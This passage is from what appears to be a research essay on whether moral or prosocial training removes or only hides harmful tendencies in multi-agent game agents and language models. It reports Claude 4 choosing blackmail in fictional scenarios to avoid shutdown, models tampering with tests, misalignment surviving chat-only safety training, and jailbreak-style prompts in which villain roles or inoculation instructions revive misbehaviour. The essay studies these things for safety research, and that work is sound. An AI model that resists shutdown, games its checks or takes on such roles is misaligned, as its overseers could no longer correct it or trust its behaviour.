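Tang and colleagues tested a return to the original reward in a simplified version of the online game Agar.io. Two players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones, and together they can surround prey that is too fast for either to catch alone. The larger player can also eat the smaller. In the standard version, the researchers first trained agents on fully shared reward, then on each agent's own reward. Joint catches fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2.0 per episode, while solo catches rose from 0.4 to 0.7 and the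 average reward rose from 3.8 to 4.3. Cooperation largely survived, but three training runs are too few to show how reliably this happens.

In a more aggressive version of the game, losing mass carries no penalty. The best agents from the first stage had trained with no bonus for eating the other player. When the researchers restored the bonus, "attacks" rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per episode. Most of these were deliberate sacrifices, in which one player split itself and let the other eat part of it, then received the same favor later. The average reward rose from 6.0 to 8.9. An evaluator who counted attacks without checking what each player lost and gained could easily mistake this cooperation for a return to aggression.

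None of these experiments measures whether harm-seeking behavior returns. Baumann and colleagues measured cooperation, but a defector in their games may care only about its own payoff. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner measured visits to a square. Tang and colleagues counted attacks, but their agents had not first learned to harm others and then learned to suppress that habit. Tennant and colleagues switched models from a selfish reward to a moral one, which is the opposite of removing a moral reward.

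### Larger groups, new rules and unfamiliar partners

Cooperation can also collapse when the reward stays the same but the group grows. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained each agent on its own reward in a version of Harvest, adding one player every 9,000 episodes. Groups of two to four kept the apple patches productive in all five runs, but groups of five or more stripped them. Agents in small groups held back because each bore a large enough share of the damage from overharvesting, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

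Willis and colleagues then let the selfish agents share gradually increasing amounts of reward. In one of the seven-player games, the group's total was 295 when agents kept 33 percent of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29 percent. If the threshold is as sharp when sharing decreases, a designer who slowly reduces sharing might see no warning before cooperation collapses. However, the researchers only increased sharing, and cooperation might persist for longer when sharing is reduced.

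An added reward that is large enough under one set of payoffs can be too small under another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fixed bonus of 2 for cooperating outweighs the 1 point an agent gains by defecting, but if all the payoffs become ten times larger, defecting gains 10 and the bonus is too small. Adding a weighted share of the co-player's payoff avoids this particular problem because the added reward grows with the payoffs. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) studies the related case of agents that give one another incentives while the game's rewards change.

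Another way to test a frozen policy is to pair it with unfamiliar co-players. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from 2021, established the standard design, in which agents train with one population and then play with strangers. Du and colleagues explain that doing well in games with mixed interests means cooperating with strangers who reciprocate and resisting those who exploit. A policy that cooperates only with its training partners can look ideal until the partners change, and so can one that cooperates with everybody.

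Tang and colleagues trained an adaptive agent for this purpose in Agar.io, using a mixture of cooperative and competitive partners. They then tested it with new partners, which switched style halfway through an episode. The table compares its reward after the switch with the rewards of agents that had specialized in one style.

| Partner's change of style | Adaptive agent | Cooperative specialist | Competitive specialist |
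|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative to competitive | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Competitive to cooperative | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The adaptive agent nearly matched the better specialist in the first case but fell well short in the second. It had learned to adjust its behavior to its partner, so testing it only with cooperative partners would not have revealed its competitive play.

Language-model agents complicate matters because they can adapt through notes and conversation history while their weights stay frozen. *OpenSocialJax* tests eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In the Cleanup version, agents combine tools to clear waste and must discover which combinations work. There are more than 57 million possible rule sets. Five copies of a model play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each agent carries a short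 list of lessons from one trial to the next.

Experience improved the agents' knowledge of the rules more reliably than their cooperation. The study measured how widely a team shared the cleaning using $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the work. This measure equals 5 when all five agents clean equally and 1 when one agent does all the cleaning, and it fell over the trials for nearly every model. In the Harvest version, every team eventually ate its last apple. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept their orchards alive much longer than the other teams and did best in the second trial, but from the third trial on, almost all of their agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile.

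The study then put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with four other models. In Cleanup, it kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had among its own copies. In Harvest, with the same weights, it gave up the restraint it had shown among its copies and helped deplete the apples. One of its notes read, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

The study shows how strongly cooperation depends on rules and partners, though it used only three maps per game. It cannot show whether suppressed harm-seeking would come back, because the researchers did not train any of the models with an added social reward, and the harm in depleting an orchard is a by-product rather than a goal.

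### When early training fixes later motives

An equilibrium analysis predicts which behaviors learning can settle on, but agents that behave identically at an equilibrium may have learned different goals. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are an example.

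The same can happen with prosocial training. An agent that cleans reliably in Cleanup may have learned to help others eat or only to remove waste. Putting some waste where it affects no apples would show which. An agent that has stopped firing its beam may have learned not to harm others, or only that firing this beam reduces its own reward. To test this, the agent could be given a button that destroys a co-player's apples without reducing its own reward, as in Take apples.

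The effect of an added reward on such goals may depend on when in training it is introduced. Macé and colleagues discuss two possibilities, one of which is that training is highly path-dependent. In that case, an agent first picks up rough motives that help it earn reward, such as harming others in certain circumstances, and some of these later become a stable goal. By then the agent may understand its training well enough to behave as the designer wants in order to keep that goal and pursue it after deployment. A prosocial term would then have to be introduced early, because a late one could produce perfect behavior in training without changing the goal.

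Acting early helps only if developers can predict which motives a training scheme will produce, and then what goal those motives will turn into. Macé and colleagues say they might give up on the approach if neural networks never learned motives about other agents' satisfaction or frustration, even after long training in games with mixed interests, or if such motives never carried over into the final goal.

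If path dependence is low, the order of training matters little, and the outcome depends on the training reward and on which solutions neural networks learn most readily. A designer could then add a prosocial term late in training and still change the network's goal, provided the network does not readily learn to deceive and the goal generalizes as intended. But further training without the term would undo the change just as easily, with the same result as training that never included it.

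In Baumann and colleagues' experiments, the effect of incentives mostly faded in one game and lasted in another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, little of the effect of 4,000 episodes with incentives remained after another 4,000 without them. In the Stag Hunt, players with the same extrinsic reward ended at 99.6 percent mutual cooperation if they had previously had incentives and at 0.004 percent if they had not. Each player is only a single number, so it has no goal that training could have fixed in place. Cooperation lasted because each player's hunting made hunting worthwhile for the other. Lasting good behavior can therefore depend on an agent's partners rather than on the agent itself, and replacing the partner with one that forages would test for this.

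Both effects can occur together in larger networks. Tennant and colleagues switched from selfish to moral reward, but this was not a clean test of path dependence because it also halved the amount of moral training.

### A test of relearning

Researchers could measure how fast a harmful habit comes back to distinguish removing it from concealing it. Psychologists use a similar measure for memory. If someone has forgotten a list of words but relearns it unusually quickly, they must have retained something.

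The experiment would need three groups of agents in a game like Gathering. Former attackers first train with a relative reward until they regularly fire at their rivals. Novices spend the same number of steps on the same map with a beam that does nothing. Marksmen learn to hit moving targets that are not agents. The marksmen are needed as a control, since former attackers might relearn to attack quickly only because they can already hit a moving rival.

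All three groups then train with the same prosocial term until they almost never attack. The experimenter then removes the term, leaving each agent with only its own extrinsic reward, makes apples scarce enough that attacking increases an agent's reward, and counts the steps until attacks reach a set rate. Suppose novices need 10 million steps, marksmen 6 million and former attackers 2 million. Aiming skill would account for about 4 million of the 8 million fewer steps that former attackers need compared with novices. The other 4 million would suggest that former attackers retained something about attacking rivals.

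| Result after withdrawal | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Former attackers relearn no faster than novices | The prosocial term removed the habit, as far as this test can detect |
| Former attackers and marksmen relearn equally fast, and faster than novices | They kept a skill |
| Former attackers relearn faster than both | They kept a tendency to attack, which the term had hidden |

The groups must attack equally rarely when the added reward is removed. For a simple policy-gradient learner, the time to relearn a rare action is roughly proportional to one over its starting probability. An agent that still attacks at 0.1 percent of opportunities would therefore relearn attacking about ten times as fast as one that attacks at 0.01 percent, even without a hidden motive. Observing the agents for a long time before removing the reward would reveal that difference, and some extra prosocial training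 could eliminate it.

Fast relearning would still not establish spite, because attacks earn reward in the final stage. A second set of copies should therefore continue learning in a game where an attacker loses a point for each attack and never gains anything from it. An ordinary learner can only unlearn attacks there. If former attackers began to attack more, they would have to be getting reward from somewhere other than the environment, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent did after its caregiver left.

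The same design could test path dependence. The experimenter would introduce the prosocial term early for some former attackers and late for others, while giving every group equal amounts of training with and without it. If the agents that received it late relearned attacks faster, the order of training would matter. To rule out recent practice as the cause, all groups would need an equally long final period with the term in place.

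## Morally trained language models under pressure to act badly

A relearning test trains a model further under a new reward. A quicker test tells the model to behave badly without changing its weights. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Arth Singh ran this quicker test on language models trained with moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rewards made most such instructions nearly ineffective, but using a well-known villain's name still made the models behave badly.

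### Instructions to play an immoral role

Singh used Gemma-2 models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. Each played against tit-for-tat and received its game payoff plus half of a moral reward. In one version, the moral reward depended on the model's move. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's written reasoning from 0 to 4.

The test scenarios did not resemble the game. In one, a poor family cannot pay for medicine for a sick child, while a wealthy customer waits. The model picks one of four actions, each rated in advance from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The model's score is the average rating, and a higher score means less ethical behavior.

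Singh then repeated the scenarios with an added instruction to take on an immoral role. There were five kinds of instruction: an argument that principles do more harm than good, an appeal to a supposed expert, a ruthless fictional character to play, a redefinition of the immoral choice as the right one, and a statement that ethical rules no longer applied. An agent could encounter such text in a retrieved document or a tool's output, but Singh put it in the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, to test its strongest form.

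The main experiment used the 27-billion-parameter model, 205 scenarios and five random seeds. A quarter of the training episodes included an immoral role, so two control groups were trained on random rewards, one with those roles and one without.

| Training | Score without pressure | Average rise under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Action reward | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Reasoning reward | 0.045 | 0.030 |
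| Random reward, immoral roles in training | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Random reward, no immoral roles | 0.058 | 0.177 |

Without pressure the models look much alike, so an ordinary test would miss most of the effect. The results with random rewards show that practice with immoral roles doesn't produce resistance by itself. Such practice also isn't necessary, since in a smaller comparison on 30 scenarios, with no immoral roles in training, scores rose by 0.162 in the untrained model but only by about 0.03 in models trained with either moral reward.

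For the model with the reasoning reward, fictional characters were the only one of the five kinds of pressure that raised the score by 0.01 or more. Naming a scheming character from *Game of Thrones* raised it from 0.045 to 0.167, which accounts for about four fifths of the remaining effect. A second named character had a similar effect, but a generic villain had almost none. Training on generic villains but not named ones doesn't seem to explain this gap, because the same gap appeared in the 30-scenario comparison, where training included neither. Singh suggests that a name gives the model a stronger identity to adopt.

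Moral training also lowered accuracy on 200 questions from a standard ethics test, from 78 percent to between 67 and 68 percent, while training with random rewards left it unchanged. Oddly, the morally trained models recovered to about 76 percent when told to invert conventional morality, so training can't have erased all the knowledge behind the lost points.

### How much the moral reward explains

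The 27-billion-parameter model cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds before training, so the action reward had almost nothing to correct. It applied in only 10 of 3,040 rollouts, yet the rise under pressure shrank by about three quarters. Singh proposes that rare but consistent rewards can still steer training.

The random rewards cannot test that idea because they arrived every time. A model trained only on the game payoff offers a partial check, since its training lacked only the action reward, and it gained almost no resistance (a rise of 0.153 on the 30 scenarios). The experiments lack a control with an equally rare reward that has no moral content.

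The evidence for the reasoning reward is stronger because the random rewards matched it in range and frequency. But Singh did not validate the judge against people's moral judgments. A model could raise its score by adopting Claude's preferences or style, and some of the benefit may come from imitating a more capable model. The ratings of the four actions also come from a single research group, with no formal check on whether raters agreed.

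Results for smaller models are weaker. In the 9-billion-parameter model, moral rewards cut the average rise from 0.180 to 0.046 (action) and 0.061 (reasoning), but did not reduce the named character's effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the differences were within the margin of error. Adding a safety warning to the prompt slightly reduced the character's effect in the largest model but often increased it in the other two.

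This is good evidence that moral training helps a model resist pressure to act badly, but it is little evidence about whether the training can remove harmful habits. The untrained model made fairly ethical choices until someone told it not to, so it had no obvious harmful habit to remove. The scenarios also don't measure spite, because a model that follows an instruction to be ruthless may have no preference about anyone's losses.

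### What changed inside the model

Singh also compared the models' activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same structure, the morally trained models scored 0.82 to 0.83 against the untrained model, while a model trained on random rewards scored 0.98.

Part of the change was simple enough to reproduce without training. Singh took the average difference between the trained and untrained models' activations at one layer, scaled it up, and added it to the untrained model's activations as it answered. This cut the rise under pressure from 0.173 to 0.054, 83 percent of the reduction from training. Against the named character, the score fell by only 29 percent.

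Singh switched off attention heads, the components that carry information between words, one at a time while the trained model played the named character. Of the 160 heads, 38 made the choices more ethical when removed and 25 made them less ethical. This suggests that training added resistance but left much of the mechanism for role-play in place. The counts are rough because Singh included any head whose removal shifted the average score over 30 scenarios by more than 0.02, while scores typically vary between scenarios by 0.15 to 0.30.

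### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

A better test of removal starts with a model that has acquired a harmful tendency. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers found an easy way to produce one in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

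*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, traces the effect to characters the model may have learned from its original training text. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features, the researchers found a feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad code may therefore work a little like naming a villain in the prompt, but with a lasting effect.

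The repair seemed to need very little data. After about 120 examples of secure code, misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent. But the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and some other misbehavior had not fully returned to its original level after longer training. The paper interprets this to mean that repair in a different domain mainly suppresses the spread of misbehavior, while the original habit remains.

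Internal features also gave an earlier warning than behavior. When only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the dubious-character feature was already more active, but the model gave no misaligned answers on the standard test.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds a second mechanism. Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakened features associated with a helpful assistant, and restoring the most important one brought misalignment below 1 percent in every model tested. Weakening such features in a normal model often had little effect, so OpenAI describes them as protective. If so, a repaired model may behave well because the protection has returned, even though the harmful tendency remains.

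### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

Anthropic's 2025 work on reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task, provides the clearest case of concealment. A model might, for example, tamper with the tests that check a program. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere. They then gave these models standard safety training on chat-style prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this training reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the misalignment remained on some agentic tests, where a model uses tools and acts on its own.

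The model passed one kind of test and failed the other with the same weights, so the safety training cannot have removed the tendency. The 70 percent figure is the worst case.

Anthropic found a related problem in Claude 4, which sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. It argues that in unfamiliar agentic settings, the model behaved like the AI systems in stories it was trained on. The model also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behavior, as with Singh's named characters, depended partly on the role it was playing.

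Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model more widely misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The models readily learned to cheat, but they didn't consistently become misaligned. Among models that had first read documents describing the cheats, Olmo-7B averaged 12.8 and 10.0 percent misaligned behavior in two runs, and Olmo-32B averaged 6.3 and 5.7 percent. Most of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where one run reached 65 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, which learned about the cheats from its prompt, showed little increase in misalignment. Low misalignment after a repair is therefore little evidence that the repair worked unless the same model was clearly misaligned before it.

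### Cues that bring misbehavior back

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common fixes by giving models prompts that resembled the harmful training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to prompts with and without this resemblance.

| Training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | A question about a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
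| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers (GPT-4o) | A code-style answer format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers (GPT-4o) | A code-style answer format | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | An educational request | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing good data with bad mostly taught the model to misbehave when given the cue. Its answers to the cue were broadly misaligned, well beyond bad code or recipes. Training on good data after the bad data worked far better. The resulting rate with the cue, 0.41 percent, was about ten times the rate without it but far below 22.3 percent, so on this measure most of the tendency was gone. A different cue might still produce more misaligned answers.

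The third repair, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that requests or excuses the bad behavior, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. This is meant to make the model associate the behavior with the instruction rather than adopt it generally. Anthropic reported that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and has begun using it to train Claude.

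Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation instruction can itself become a trigger for the trained behavior. They used data that teaches a model to adopt Hitler's persona when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format answered "Hitler" 31 percent of the time. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so, but the rate approached 100 percent when the researchers restored the training instruction. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back. A different inoculation prompt gave a much narrower trigger, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

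The effect was smaller under conditions closer to Anthropic's. In a separate experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time when the instruction was restored after training on another model's responses, and 11.6 percent after training on its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

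Later work supports this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revived suppressed behavior most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Similarity in wording predicted this less well. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token to set the bad behavior apart, but all the related cues it tested raised misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent this.

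In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to answer as it would without it. Misalignment fell to near zero in three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt lost their effect too. This goes further than a fix that works only when the cue is absent. However, the developer has to know the cue, which is easy when it is an inoculation prompt and much harder when it comes from a few bad examples in a large dataset.

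### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would generalize to situations it did not cover. They began with scenarios similar to their tests, where an AI could reach its goal unethically. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI declined to act unethically lowered its rate of misaligned behavior from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

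Such a result can be misleading, because training on scenarios close to a test can improve the score without improving the model's behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios of this kind, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers had more success with conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model trained on them did better on a broader assessment. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

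Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In similar experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. That is encouraging, but the later training rewarded harmless behavior, so it gave the model no reason to relearn harmful behavior. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models still committed sabotage and other misconduct in new simulated scenarios.

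### Retraining and internal signs

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, came closest to a relearning test. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. When they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. In an earlier run, where the safe answers were much longer, 40 safe examples had seemed to fix the model permanently, since the second round had little effect.

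*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the finding that the repair works still holds after this correction, but the finding about its durability does not. Becoming misaligned again proves a hidden tendency only if the repaired model gets there faster than a fresh model.

Studies of model internals have not yet settled the question. Rao and colleagues found that the onset of misalignment did not consistently coincide with an abrupt shift in the fine-tuned weights, although earlier work had linked the two. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) identified a direction in one model's activations that corresponded to misalignment from training on insecure code. Removing that direction from a copy of the model trained on bad medical advice made the copy more misaligned, whereas removing the copy's own misalignment direction made it less so.

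*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that adjusting the right feature can almost eliminate misaligned answers, in one case cutting their rate from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. However, the features that most easily make an aligned model misaligned are not always the ones that repair a misaligned model. If a known harmful feature is still active after a repair, the developer has good reason to keep investigating. Finding that feature inactive is much weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the same misbehavior can depend on different features in different models.
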